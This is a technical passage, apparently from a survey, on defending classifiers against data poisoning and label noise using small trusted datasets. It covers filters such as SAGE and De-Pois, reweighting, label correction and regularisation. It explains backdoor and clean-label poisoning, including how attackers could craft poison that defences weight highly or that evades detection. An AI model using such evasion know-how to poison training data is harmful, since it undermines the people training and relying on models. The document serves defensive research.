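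Even a score of 0.9 may not show that a filter works well. The published accuracy, recall and F1 of De-Pois are most consistent with each other if about four-fifths of the test examples belonged to the class whose recall was measured, which suggests that this class was the clean data. With one poisoned example for every five clean ones, a filter that accepted everything would have an accuracy of 0.83 and an F1 of 0.91, so a score of 0.7 on either measure would be worse than using no filter. On a dataset of house prices, De-Pois had an accuracy of 0.84 and an F1 of 0.91, almost the same as accepting everything.

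On clean-label poison, De-Pois also did worse than Deep k-NN, a filter that uses no trusted set. Deep k-NN rejects an image if most of its nearest neighbours in a network's internal representation have a different label. When the trusted share was 5%, Deep k-NN's accuracy was 0.92, compared with 0.76 for De-Pois. However, De-Pois covers more kinds of attack, including flipped labels, which can mislead a filter that relies on neighbours' labels.

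Chen and colleagues also tested trusted sets that contained some poison. This lowered accuracy and F1 by about 10% on average, and performance fell quickly once more than 20% of the set was poisoned. This decline is much gentler than in the defences that a single bad image can break. Performance also fell as the researchers reduced the number of classes in the trusted set from ten to five, because the generator can't make convincing examples of the missing classes.

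Training the two GANs took about 20 minutes for every 500 CIFAR-10 images on the graphics card that Chen and colleagues used. If the time grows in proportion to the number of images, a full training set would take more than a day. Once the GANs were trained, scoring 1,000 images took about a tenth of a second.

### Using known poison as well as known clean data

De-Pois compares every example with clean data. SAGE, which Han and colleagues published in 2026, also uses a few examples that the defender has confirmed as poisoned. Its standard verified set for CIFAR-10 contains just 22 images: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones.

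A classifier trained on only the 22 verified images would overfit them badly, so Han and colleagues instead train SAGE's network on CIFAR-100, a separate dataset with 100 classes. The network turns each image into a list of 256 numbers. During training, it has to predict the labels of some images from their similarity to others, so it learns to give similar lists to images of the same class. The researchers then freeze the network and use it to compare each untrusted image with the 22 verified ones.

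For an untrusted image *i* and a verified image *j*, the similarity *s*ᵢⱼ is 1 if their lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. Let *g*ⱼ be 1 if the verified image is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. The poison score is a weighted average:

$$\hat g_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}\, g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}}$$

SAGE removes the image if the score is 0.5 or more. The number τ, which the network learns while training on CIFAR-100, sets how strongly the closest verified images dominate the average.

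Take τ = 13.05 and three verified images. The untrusted image has a similarity of 0.9 to a poisoned one, and of 0.7 and 0.5 to two clean ones:

| Verified image | Similarity | Weight | *g* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 0.9 | *e*^11.745 ≈ 126,100 | 1 |
| Clean | 0.7 | *e*^9.135 ≈ 9,300 | 0 |
| Clean | 0.5 | *e*^6.525 ≈ 700 | 0 |

The score is 126,100 / 136,100 ≈ 0.93, so SAGE removes the image.

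Han and colleagues report two values of τ for what appears to be the same design, 13.05 in one comparison and 3.53 in another. With 3.53, the score in this example falls to 0.58. The difference matters more with the full verified set, which has 20 clean images and two poisoned ones. If an untrusted image is equally similar to all the clean images, its similarity to the poisoned ones must be higher by 0.18 to reach a score of 0.5 when τ is 13.05, and by 0.65 when τ is 3.53. Few poisoned images are likely to reach the larger margin.

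SAGE needs little compute. Training the network took about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and checking 50,000 images took four minutes. The same network works for every verified set, so a defender who confirms another poisoned image only needs to repeat the four-minute check.

Finding the two poisoned images is harder. If 1% of the data is poisoned, an inspector who missed nothing would have to examine about 200 random images to find two. Professional inspectors missed over 86% of poison that changes only the image, so they would need to examine more than 1,400. A defender investigating a known attack may find examples much faster, for instance by tracing them to one supplier.

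### What SAGE catches and what it misses

Han and colleagues first tested three clean-label attacks that use no trigger, each at three strengths. Every attack altered 500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images to make a model misclassify one chosen image. On average, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500. It removed 769 to 995 images in total (1.5% to 2.0% of the data), and 35% to 51% of those were clean.

After filtering, the attacks succeeded in at most 5% of trials. Without a defence, two of them had succeeded in 75% to 100% of trials. The third, feature collision, had succeeded in only 15% to 35%, so stopping it is weaker evidence that the filter works.

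SAGE did less well against backdoors. The next test used four clean-label backdoor attacks, each poisoning 10% of one class, or 1% of the whole dataset. The table compares SAGE with FLARE, a filter that uses no trusted data. FLARE splits the examples into two groups by the activity they produce inside a network, then removes one group.

| Backdoor | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, SAGE | Attack success, FLARE | Accuracy, SAGE | Accuracy, FLARE |
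|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91% | 13% | 5% | 93% | 54% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 90% | 27% | 7% | 95% | 55% |
| Wicked-Blended | 94% | 46% | 10% | 95% | 46% |
| Wicked-SIG | 94% | 34% | 7% | 94% | 49% |

FLARE blocked more attacks than SAGE, but the resulting model misclassified about half of all ordinary images. SAGE kept the model useful but left a working backdoor. Even at a success rate of 13%, an attacker with five independent attempts would succeed at least once about half the time. Against Narcissus, three other filters also had lower attack success rates than SAGE, and their accuracy was 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points lower.

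On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, SAGE found only 126 of 250 poisoned images. The attack's success rate still fell from 30% to 10%, and Han and colleagues suggest that the attack fails once enough poisoned images are removed. But with 20 trials, that is a drop from six successes to two, which could easily be due to chance.

SAGE relies on the remaining poison resembling the verified poison, so an attacker could try to evade it by making the poisoned images more varied. The researchers did not test what happens if one of the verified "clean" images is really poisoned, which could matter a great deal with only two clean images per class. The network may also transfer less well to images unlike those in CIFAR-100, such as medical scans.

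### How much clean data a filter discards

A low attack success rate says little about a filter unless we also know how much data it removed. Han and colleagues compared SAGE with several other filters against gradient matching, a clean-label attack whose poisoned images push the model's weights in the same direction as a mislabelled copy of the target would. These are the results at medium strength:

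| Filter | Poison removed, out of 500 | Total removed | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 95% | 94.9% |
| SAGE | 480 | 897 | 5% | 89.9% |
| Deep k-NN | 39 | 225 | 10% | 90.1% |
| EPIC | 60 | 20,174 | 5% | 87.9% |

EPIC groups examples by their gradients during training and drops those that are isolated from the rest, without using any trusted examples. The attack succeeded as often against EPIC as against SAGE, but EPIC discarded 40% of the dataset, more than 20 times as many images as SAGE did. Removing 40% of the images at random would have removed about 200 poisoned ones, whereas EPIC removed 60. EPIC may have removed the few poisoned images that mattered most, or the attack may have failed for some other reason.

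Deep k-NN removed only 225 images, less than 0.5% of the data, and left 461 poisoned images in place. Yet attack success fell from 95% to 10%, and accuracy fell by almost five points. Removing so few images is unlikely to explain either change, so the models trained after filtering probably also differed from the undefended ones in some other way.

This also affects how to interpret SAGE's accuracy losses, which ranged from 0.3 to 5.1 percentage points across the trigger-free attacks on CIFAR-10. The largest losses all came from gradient matching, where every filter had similar or larger losses, so SAGE's filtering may have caused only a small part of them. The number of poisoned images removed is better evidence here, and SAGE removed far more than the other filters. Meta-Sift, whose ranking Han and colleagues used in reverse to discard the 1,000 most suspicious images, never found more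 than about 105 of the 500 poisoned images. However, SAGE started with two poisoned images that someone had already identified, which its rivals did not have.

The share of removed images that are clean also depends on how many images are poisoned. In the trigger-free tests, SAGE removed about 270 to 505 clean images. If the attackers had poisoned only 50 images and SAGE had made mistakes at the same rate, 85% to 91% of the images it removed would have been clean.

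### Why filters remove rare but correct examples

The clean examples that a filter removes are often rare ones, which can look like poisoned examples because both differ from most of the data. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) notes that filters based on outliers can flag harmless examples. Trusted data reduces this problem only if it includes similar rare examples.

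Filters that measure an example's effect have this weakness because the trusted set may lack the cases that the example would help classify. Suppose a new kind of spam copies the wording of parcel notices. A correctly labelled example of it trains the spam filter to treat that wording as a sign of spam. If the 50 validation emails include genuine parcel notices but none of the new spam, RONI detects only the harm the example does and rejects it.

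Influence estimates tend to give rare examples large scores. Koh and Liang show that, for a standard linear classifier, an example has more influence when its loss is higher and when it lies in a direction in which the rest of the data varies little. Rare examples often have both properties. A defender who removes every example with a large score, whether its effect is good or bad, will therefore lose many rare ones.

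SAGE can make the same mistake because its formula compares only relative similarities, even when an image is unlike everything in the verified set. Suppose a rare image has a similarity of 0.30 to the verified poisoned image and of 0.25 and 0.20 to the two verified clean ones. With τ = 13.05, its poison score is 0.56, and SAGE removes it. This mistake is less likely with twenty verified clean images than with two, provided that the twenty cover the classes well.

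Han and colleagues measured the effect of poor coverage. When the trusted clean images included the same number from every class, SAGE wrongly removed about 180 to 220 clean images. When they were drawn at random without balancing the classes, SAGE wrongly removed about 1,500 to 2,200, and it needed about five verified poisoned images, instead of two, to find a similar amount of poison.

Balancing the classes doesn't protect rare kinds of example within a class. Suppose a company has 50,000 training emails, including 500 genuine hospital appointment letters, and its data filter wrongly removes 500 clean emails. If the removals are spread evenly, the company loses about five appointment letters and the model hardly changes. But if the trusted set contains no appointment letters, the filter might remove nearly all 500, and the model would have to classify future letters by how much they resemble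 other mail.

If the model then got half of these letters wrong, its overall error rate would rise by only 0.5 percentage points, because they make up 1% of mail. A trusted test set of 500 emails would contain about five of them, or possibly none if it came from the same source as the set that guided the filter. The defender could conclude that the filter had worked perfectly even though patients were missing their appointments.

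Strong regularisation also makes rare patterns harder to learn, but it leaves the examples in the data, so the defender can recover the patterns by weakening the penalty. This doesn't work once a filter has removed the examples, so a defender should keep the rejected examples and check a sample of them before training the final model.

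## Reweighting and relabelling untrusted data

A defender can keep all the data and use the trusted set to adjust how much each example counts in training. Another option is to correct for systematic errors in the labels. Wrong labels still contain information if the mistakes follow a pattern, and filtering out those examples would discard it.

### Correcting for a pattern of mistakes

In the earlier example, annotators mark 40% of spam as legitimate but never make the opposite mistake. A defender who knew the 40% figure could correct for it. If annotators label 42% of a certain kind of email "spam", the true share must be 0.42 / 0.6 = 70%.

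Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, built this correction into training and called it Gold Loss Correction, or GLC. It describes the mistakes with a matrix *C*, in which *C*ᵢⱼ is the probability that an example of true class *i* has the recorded label *j*. The method has three steps:

1. Train a classifier on the untrusted data, wrong labels included. It learns to predict the recorded label, not the true one.
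2. Run this classifier on the trusted examples of each class and average its predicted probabilities. The average for class *i* is row *i* of the matrix.
3. Train a new classifier to predict the true class. On untrusted examples, convert its predictions with the matrix before comparing them with the recorded labels. On trusted examples, use the ordinary loss.

Suppose the trusted set contains three spam emails. The classifier from step 1 predicts probabilities of (0.6, 0.4), (0.7, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.5) for the labels "spam" and "legitimate". These average to (0.6, 0.4), so spam has a 40% chance of being labelled "legitimate". The row for legitimate email is (0, 1), because the annotators never call it spam.

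If *s* holds the new classifier's predicted probabilities for the true classes, the corrected prediction is

$$\tilde{s} = C^{\top} s$$

If the new classifier assigns an email a 70% probability of being spam, the corrected probability of the label "spam" is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.42. This matches the rate at which annotators label such emails as spam, so predicting 70% gives the lowest loss. After training, the defender drops the matrix and uses the 70% directly, so the filter blocks the email.

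Averaging probabilities is better than counting the most likely label for each trusted example. Here, "spam" is the top label for two emails and tied for the third, so a count would miss most of the mistakes. On CIFAR-10, the counting version had an average error of 14.2%, compared with 6.9% for GLC.

### When trusted labels help most

Hendrycks and colleagues corrupted labels at eleven strengths, from 0% to 100%, and the table gives error rates averaged over all eleven. Uniform corruption replaces a label with a random class. Flipping changes labels from each class to one other class. Similar-class corruption picks a random class from the same group, so a bed may be relabelled as a couch but not as a beaver. "Forward correction" also uses a matrix, but estimates it without information about which labels are trustworthy.

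| Dataset and corruption | No correction | Forward correction | GLC, 5% trusted | GLC, 25% trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, uniform | 31.9% | 9.1% | 9.0% | 6.4% |
| CIFAR-10, flipped | 53.3% | 38.6% | 6.6% | 6.1% |
| CIFAR-100, uniform | 48.8% | 47.7% | 42.4% | 27.3% |
| CIFAR-100, similar classes | 50.9% | 51.0% | 34.8% | 25.4% |
| CIFAR-100, flipped | 62.1% | 61.6% | 27.1% | 24.7% |

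Training on the 5% trusted set alone gave average errors of 39.6% on CIFAR-10 and 82.4% on CIFAR-100, so the untrusted data was well worth keeping.

With uniform corruption on CIFAR-10, using 2,500 trusted images hardly improved on forward correction. The correct label stays the most common one unless the corruption is total, so a method can estimate the pattern of mistakes without trusted data. When flips move more than half of a class's labels to one other class, the wrong label becomes the most common, and a method cannot detect this from the untrusted data alone. On film reviews with two possible labels, uncorrected training under flips had an average error of 49.2%, about the same as guessing, because the model learned the labels backwards at high corruption strengths. With 1,250 trusted reviews, GLC reduced the average error to 25.2%.

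GLC needs few trusted examples to estimate the matrix. With flipped labels on CIFAR-100 and 25 trusted images per class, replacing the estimate with the true matrix lowered the average error by only about one percentage point. But GLC doesn't always help. On photographs of house numbers with uniform corruption and 1% trusted data, its average error was 28.1%, compared with 25.5% without correction.

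### Mistakes that depend on the example

A single matrix gives every member of a class the same chance of each wrong label, but real annotators are more likely to mislabel a blurred picture than a sharp one. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a similar kind of error by taking labels from a poorly trained classifier, whose mistakes depended on the image. Only 40% of its CIFAR-10 labels were correct.

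GLC then helped much less. With 500 trusted images, its error was 26.9%, compared with 28.3% without correction. With 5,000, its error was 19.2%, compared with 25.9%. The gain was small partly because the uncorrected model already did well despite 60% wrong labels.

With 5,000 trusted images, a relabelling method called distillation had an error of 17.8%, slightly better than GLC. Distillation trains a network on the trusted set, then replaces each untrusted label with a mixture of that label and the network's prediction. The correction can therefore vary between images, but the network has to be good enough to relabel them. With only 500 trusted images, distillation had an error of 60.4%.

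An attacker can exploit the same assumption. Suppose parcel notices make up 1% of legitimate email, and an attacker labels all of them "spam". The matrix records a 1% chance that legitimate email is labelled "spam", as if the mistakes were spread over all legitimate email. But every parcel notice has that label, so the new classifier fits the data best by treating parcel notices as certain to be spam, exactly as it would without the correction. A few trusted parcel notices would be evidence against this, but a small random trusted set may contain none.

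### Weighting examples by their gradients

In *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018) weight each training example according to whether learning from it would lower the loss on trusted data. This method makes no assumption about which classes annotators confuse.

Let *g*ᵢ be the gradient of training example *i*, and *g*_T the average gradient of a batch of trusted examples. If example *i* has weight εᵢ and the step size is *a*, one training step changes the model's weights from *w* to *w* − *a* Σ εᵢ*g*ᵢ. For a small step, the trusted loss becomes

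$$L_{\text{trusted}}(w') \;\approx\; L_{\text{trusted}}(w) - a\sum_i \varepsilon_i\, (g_T\cdot g_i)$$

Putting more weight on example *i* therefore lowers the trusted loss in proportion to the inner product *g*_T · *g*ᵢ. The method uses this product as the example's weight, but sets negative weights to zero because they would train the model to do worse on those examples, which tends to make training unstable. It then rescales the weights in each batch to add up to 1.

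Suppose the trusted gradient is (1, 0) and a batch has three examples:

| Example gradient | Inner product with (1, 0) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.1) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| (0.2, 0.9) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| (−1, 0) | −1 | 0 |

The third example would move the model in the opposite direction from the trusted data, so it gets no weight in this step. The rule resembles an influence estimate without the Hessian, recomputed for every batch. An example with no weight in one batch can get some in a later one, whereas a filter removes it permanently. The extra calculations roughly triple training time.

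Many older methods set weights from an example's loss alone, which requires the defender to know what is wrong with the data. When labels are wrong, low-loss examples should get more weight, but when a class is rare, the examples that need more weight often have a high loss. The gradient rule can handle both cases. Ren and colleagues trained a network to tell 4s from 9s with 200 times as many 9s as 4s. With ten trusted images, the error rate rose by only about two percentage points.

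### What regularisation achieved without trusted data

The same experiments included an unusually informative control. Ren and colleagues gave every example in each batch a random weight, with about half of the weights at zero. These weights have nothing to do with which labels are wrong, so they can only act as regularisation. The table shows test accuracy with 40% of labels corrupted, either to random classes or all to one class:

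| Method | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-100, random | CIFAR-10, one class | CIFAR-100, one class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.0% | 50.7% | 59.5% | 37.8% |
| Early stopping | – | – | 65.0% | 39.1% |
| Random weights | 86.1% | 58.0% | 69.5% | 36.6% |
| Trusted set alone | 46.6% | 9.9% | 15.9% | 8.1% |
| Ordinary training, then fine-tuning on trusted set | 78.7% | 54.5% | 82.8% | 54.2% |
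| Early stopping, then fine-tuning on trusted set | – | – | 85.2% | 55.2% |
| Learning to reweight | 86.9% | 61.3% | 86.7% | 59.3% |

The random-corruption tests used 1,000 trusted images and a larger network. The one-class tests used ten trusted images per class.

With random corruption on CIFAR-10, weighting examples at random gave almost all the benefit of learning the weights. Fine-tuning the randomly weighted model on the trusted images raised its accuracy to 86.6%, so using the trusted set to choose weights added only about 0.4 points, which is close to the experiment's margin of error. Ordinary dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, was not enough. The network in the top row used it, and its accuracy still fell from 95.5% with correct labels to 68.0% with corrupted ones.

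When all the mislabelled images were assigned to one class, regularisation alone helped much less. Random weights reached 69.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 86.7% for learning to reweight. But early stopping followed by fine-tuning on only 100 trusted images came within 1.5 points of that more complicated method. Ren and colleagues tuned their baselines on noisy labels, so the early-stopping results might have been better with trusted data to choose the stopping point.

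More trusted images brought little further gain. In a similar test, accuracy with 15 trusted images was about two points lower than with larger sets, and it stopped improving after about 100. Fine-tuning needed about 1,000 to match reweighting. The trusted set mainly guides the reweighting, so the model doesn't have to learn the whole task from it.

### Sharing one rule or storing every weight

Learning to reweight recomputes each example's weight for every batch, so the weights can fluctuate. *Meta-Weight-Net* (Shu, Xie and colleagues, 2019) instead uses a small network to compute each weight from the example's loss. Meta-Sift also uses such a network, but Meta-Weight-Net trains it on the trusted set while the classifier is training. Examples with the same loss get the same weight, which leaves much less freedom to overfit the trusted set.

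The learned rule adapts to the problem. It gave high-loss examples less weight when the data had wrong labels and more weight when it had rare classes. On Clothing1M, a million shop photographs with labels taken from sellers' text, the weight rose with the loss and then fell, so moderately difficult examples got more weight than easy ones or those that were probably mislabelled.

Shu and colleagues compared several methods on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 trusted images. Self-paced learning, which uses no trusted data, favours low-loss examples. For the last row, they used a smaller network and moved the labels to two particular classes.

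| Corrupted labels | Ordinary training | Self-paced learning | Learning to reweight | GLC | Meta-Weight-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 90.8% | 92.4% | 94.3% | 94.5% |
| 40%, random | 68.1% | 86.4% | 86.9% | 88.3% | 89.3% |
| 60%, random | 53.1% | 53.1% | 82.2% | 83.5% | 84.1% |
| 40%, two classes | 70.8% | 81.6% | 85.7% | 88.9% | 87.5% |

Trusted data made only a small difference with 40% random corruption, but a large one with 60%. Self-paced learning's collapse at 60% exaggerates the benefit of trusted data, because another method without it, which mixes each label with the model's own prediction, still reached 73.5%. GLC did best when the mistakes followed a pattern between classes, the kind of error its matrix describes.

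All of these defences lowered accuracy when the labels were correct. The drop can be larger on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, learning to reweight scored 73.0%, compared with 80.0% for ordinary training. A defender who suspects very little poison might do better with ordinary training.

The rankings also differ between papers. Hendrycks and colleagues found that learning to reweight had an average error of 70.0% on CIFAR-100, worse than the 54.4% for no correction. In Shu and colleagues' test with 40% random corruption, learning to reweight was almost as accurate as GLC, and both were about ten percentage points more accurate than ordinary training. Hendrycks and colleagues included corruption of up to 100% and used a different network, which may explain part of the disagreement.

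Data hypercleaning gives each training example one weight for the whole of training. An early example is the data-cleaning experiment in *Forward and Reverse Gradient-Based Hyperparameter Optimization* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2017). The defender treats the weights as hyperparameters in a bilevel problem and retrains the model after each adjustment to them. Unlike learning to reweight, data hypercleaning accounts for an example's effect over many training steps.

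*Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization* (2018) learned a weight for each training image while training a simple digit classifier on 5,000 MNIST images, half of them mislabelled. The method marked an image as corrupted if its weight fell below about 0.047. It had to choose 5,000 image weights, a number comparable to the 7,850 weights in the classifier.

Looking back over a long training run takes a lot of memory, because the usual method stores the model at every step. For a network with ten million weights and 100 steps, that is a billion numbers. Mehra and Hamm (2019), in *Penalty Method for Inversion-Free Deep Bilevel Optimization*, avoid this by adjusting the model and the example weights in turn. Their method minimises

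$$L_{\text{trusted}}(w) + \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\big\lVert \nabla_w L_{\text{untrusted}}(w,h)\big\rVert^2$$

where *h* holds the example weights. The second term is zero when *w* is fully trained on the weighted data. Raising γ gradually forces the solution towards that condition without storing the whole training run.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods are more accurate than these, but the gap between methods with and without trusted data is often small. In *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels*, Zhang, Holtz and colleagues (2025) tested FBR, a simpler form of reweighting, with 2,000 trusted images. FBR compares each training image's representation in the network's last hidden layer with those of the trusted images. An image gains weight if it resembles trusted images with the same label and loses weight if it resembles those with a different label. This avoids the trial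 update that makes learning to reweight slow. FINE, the strongest earlier method in most of their tests, selects examples that are probably clean without using a trusted set.

| Dataset and corrupted labels | Ordinary training | FINE | FBR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% random | 87.0% | 91.0% | 92.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 50% random | 78.2% | 87.3% | 87.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% similar classes | 85.0% | 89.5% | 90.6% |
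| CIFAR-100, 20% random | 58.7% | 70.3% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 50% random | 42.5% | 64.2% | 65.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% similar classes | 42.7% | 61.7% | 73.2% |

As with GLC, FBR's largest gain came on CIFAR-100 when the mistakes were systematic. Its advantage elsewhere was at most about three points, and FINE was slightly ahead on CIFAR-10 with 50% random corruption.

On Clothing1M, where the labelling mistakes are real, ordinary training reached 68.9% accuracy. A robust loss, which limits the effect of labels that the model considers very unlikely, reached 71.0%. Early-learning regularisation, which penalises predictions that move away from the model's early ones, reached 72.9%, and FBR reached 74.2%. Early-learning regularisation therefore achieved about three-quarters of FBR's improvement over ordinary training without using trusted examples.

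Research on data hypercleaning now mostly compares ways of solving the bilevel problem. *Natural Hypergradient Descent* (2026) still uses MNIST with 50% label noise, which is weak evidence about attacks on modern models. *Understanding the Generalization of Bilevel Programming in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2026) uses five different splits of the data to guard against overfitting a single trusted set. Its version of hypercleaning was better than two older ones at both classification and finding corrupted labels. It creates the splits by moving training examples that the model rates as clean into the validation data. An attacker could exploit this, because any poison that looks clean would then help determine the weights.

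### After the model has fitted the trusted set

Reweighting can stop working once the model has learned the trusted examples. Zhang and colleagues explain why for two classes with labels +1 and −1. Let *u* be the model's prediction minus the label, and let *K*ᵢⱼ be the similarity between training example *i* and trusted example *j*. The weight of example *i* moves in the direction of

$$u_i\sum_j K_{ij}\,u_j$$

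Suppose the model starts by predicting 0 for everything, and a trusted photograph of a cat has the label +1, so its *u* is −1. An untrusted photograph of a cat, with a similarity of 0.5 to the trusted one, also has a *u* of −1 if it is correctly labelled +1. The product of the similarity and the two *u* values is then 0.5, so the untrusted photograph's weight rises. If it is mislabelled −1, its *u* is +1 and the product is −0.5, so its weight falls.

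Once the model predicts 0.99 for the trusted cat, the trusted *u* is only −0.01, and both signals shrink by a factor of 100. Small approximation errors can then outweigh them. Zhang and colleagues prove that training goes through three phases. First, the weights separate clean examples from mislabelled ones. They then stay separated until the model has nearly fitted the trusted set. After that, mislabelled examples are no longer guaranteed to keep a weight of zero. The proof assumes a very wide network and classes that are easy to tell apart.

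In their MNIST experiment, the weights of mislabelled images drifted only slightly and slowly in the last phase. This may be why Ren and colleagues found that their method didn't need early stopping. However, Zhang and colleagues also report that Meta-Weight-Net overfits markedly when labels are noisy. Learning to reweight could overfit too, because it rescales the weights in each batch to sum to 1, which turns even tiny, unreliable signals into full-sized weights.

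The signal for reweighting fades as the model fits the trusted set, so a sensible precaution is to stop reweighting when the loss on the trusted examples levels off near zero. FBR avoids this fading by using agreement between labels in place of the trusted *u*.

### Poison that gets a high weight

The main tests of these methods used random label errors or rare classes. An attacker who knows the defence can design poison that the defence will rate as useful.

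The inner product ignores any part of an example's gradient at right angles to the trusted gradient. If a poisoned example with gradient (1, 3) is added to the earlier batch, its inner product with the trusted gradient (1, 0) is 1, the highest in the batch. After rescaling, it has half the total weight, and the combined gradient is (0.84, 1.63). The model performs better on the trusted data, but it moves almost twice as far in a direction that the trusted data does not test.

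Clean-label backdoors can produce gradients that partly align with those of trusted data, without any special effort by the attacker. If a photograph of a dog contains a trigger and has the label "dog", part of its gradient helps the model recognise ordinary dogs, and the rest can teach the model to associate the trigger with the label. Meta-Weight-Net has a different weakness, because it bases each example's weight only on its loss. A network often learns a trigger quickly, so the poisoned examples soon have a low loss and get the same weight as easy clean ones.

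GLC doesn't help against this either, because every recorded label is correct and GLC's matrix therefore contains no mistakes to undo. A defender worried about backdoors would need trusted examples of the attack, as SAGE uses, or a way to repair the model afterwards.

### Learning when most of the data is bad

A few trusted examples can sometimes make a dataset useful even if most of it is bad. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) proved this in *Learning from Untrusted Data* for their semi-verified model, in which a fraction α of a large dataset is genuine, an attacker may choose the rest, and the learner also has a few verified examples.

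If only 20% of the data is genuine, an attacker can create four false groups that look as plausible as the real one, and no method can tell from this data alone which group is real. A method can still produce a short list of candidate answers, at least one of which is close to the truth, and a few verified examples can then identify a good one. The number of verified examples needed grows only logarithmically with the length of the list.

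For estimating an average in many dimensions, the guaranteed error is roughly

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{\alpha}}$$

apart from a constant factor, where σ limits how much genuine examples vary in any one direction. With α = 0.2, this is about 3.4σ. In 1,000 dimensions, a single verified example is typically about 32σ from the average, so the untrusted data helps a great deal. But the average of *k* verified examples is off by about 32σ/√*k*. With about 90, the trusted set alone would match the guarantee if the constant were 1, and collecting more untrusted data would not lower the bound.

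The result is much weaker for classification. For a standard linear classifier, the bound on the extra loss is, again up to a constant, about 1/√α, or 2.2 when α = 0.2. A model that gives every input a 50% chance of each class has a loss of only 0.69, so the bound guarantees nothing. The result therefore doesn't support the idea that a few trusted examples can rescue a poisoned neural network, though it doesn't prove that learning is impossible.

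According to *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025), earlier methods of this kind produced only inaccurate lists, so the final answer was inaccurate too. Defenders also have to decide whether to choose which examples to verify or to check a random sample. *Distribution Testing in the Presence of Arbitrarily Dominant Noise with Verification Queries* (2025) found nearly optimal checking strategies for some basic statistical tests, but left the question open for learning in general.

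### Sources of unequal quality

A defender often knows more about suppliers than about individual examples. Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025), in *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, studied data in which each example has a known probability of being corrupt. For estimating the average of a bounded quantity, they proved that a simple cut-off is optimal up to a constant factor. The defender uses every example whose corruption rate is at most *t* and discards the rest, with *t* chosen to minimise

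$$\frac{1}{N(t)} + t^2$$

where *N*(*t*) is the number of examples kept. The first term is the random error and the second is the possible effect of the corruption.

Suppose the defender has 100 trusted examples, 1,000 with a corruption rate of 2% and 10,000 with a rate of 20%. Using only the trusted examples gives a worst-case error of 0.01. Adding the 2% group reduces this to about 0.0013, but then adding the 20% group raises it to 0.04, so the best choice is to discard the largest group. More refined weights sometimes did better in simulations, but for this problem they can't improve the worst case by more than a constant factor. The defender needs only rough estimates of the corruption rates.

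If the defender doesn't know the rates, the trusted set can help estimate how far to rely on each supplier. Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, measure a supplier's discrepancy *d*ᵢ, the largest difference that any model in the chosen class shows between its average loss on the supplier's data and on the trusted set. They then choose weights αᵢ that add up to 1 and minimise

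$$\sum_i \alpha_i d_i + \lambda\sqrt{\sum_i \frac{\alpha_i^2}{m_i}}$$

where *m*ᵢ is the number of examples from supplier *i*. The first term favours suppliers whose data resembles the trusted set. The second favours using a lot of data, and the defender can set λ by cross-validation on the trusted set.

With λ = 1, 100 trusted examples and 10,000 examples from a supplier, the supplier's data gets about 93% of the weight if its discrepancy is 0.05, and the trusted set gets the rest. If the discrepancy is 0.10 or more, the supplier's data gets no weight.

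The comparison works only if the class of models is fairly simple. A network that can memorise anything could fit all of a supplier's labels and get every trusted example wrong, so even an honest supplier would have the largest possible discrepancy. The method also can't detect a small amount of poison. If 0.1% of a supplier's otherwise clean data contains a backdoor, the poison can change any model's error rate on that data by at most 0.1 percentage points, so the supplier keeps almost all of its weight.

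## Limiting the damage with regularisation

Filtering and reweighting work only if the defender can tell poisoned examples from clean ones. Regularisation leaves every example in the training data and limits how far any one example, poisoned or clean, can move the model.

### How a weight penalty limits the effect of poison

For a standard linear classifier with an L2 penalty, we can calculate the limit. Suppose an attacker replaces *k* of the *n* training examples, and no example's gradient is longer than *G*. The trained weights then move by at most

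$$\lVert w_{\text{poisoned}}-w_{\text{clean}}\rVert \;\le\; \frac{2Gk}{\lambda n}$$

At the clean solution, the average gradient of the examples and the gradient of the penalty cancel out. Replacing one example can at most remove a gradient of length *G* and add another of the same length in the opposite direction, so replacing *k* of the *n* examples shifts the average gradient by at most 2*Gk*/*n*. The penalty's opposing gradient grows by λ for each unit the weights move, so they must settle within 2*Gk*/(λ*n*) of the clean solution. With 1% poison and *G* = 1, the weights can move by at most 0.2 if λ is 0.1, but by up to 20 if λ is 0.001.

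The bound is useful only if *G* has a limit. The fixed range of pixel values helps limit it, but with squared error, an example whose target is a thousand times too large can have a gradient about a thousand times too long. Training a neural network can also lead to many different solutions, so the bound doesn't strictly apply to neural networks.

A small example shows what the penalty costs. Suppose a model predicts a number from two sensor readings. The first reading has a variance of 1 and always equals the target, while the second has a variance of 0.1 and is irrelevant. An attacker replaces a fraction *p* of the training examples with ones where the first reading is 0, the second is 1 and the target is 10. If the loss is half the mean squared error and there is plenty of data, the trained weights are

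$$w_1=\frac{1-p}{1-p+\lambda}\qquad w_2=\frac{10p}{0.1(1-p)+p+\lambda}$$

The correct weights are 1 and 0, so the mean squared error on clean data is (1 − *w*₁)² + 0.1*w*₂². A model that always predicts 0 has an error of 1.

| Poisoning rate | Error with no penalty | Error with λ = 0.4 | Best λ | Error with best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
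| 5% | 1.19 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
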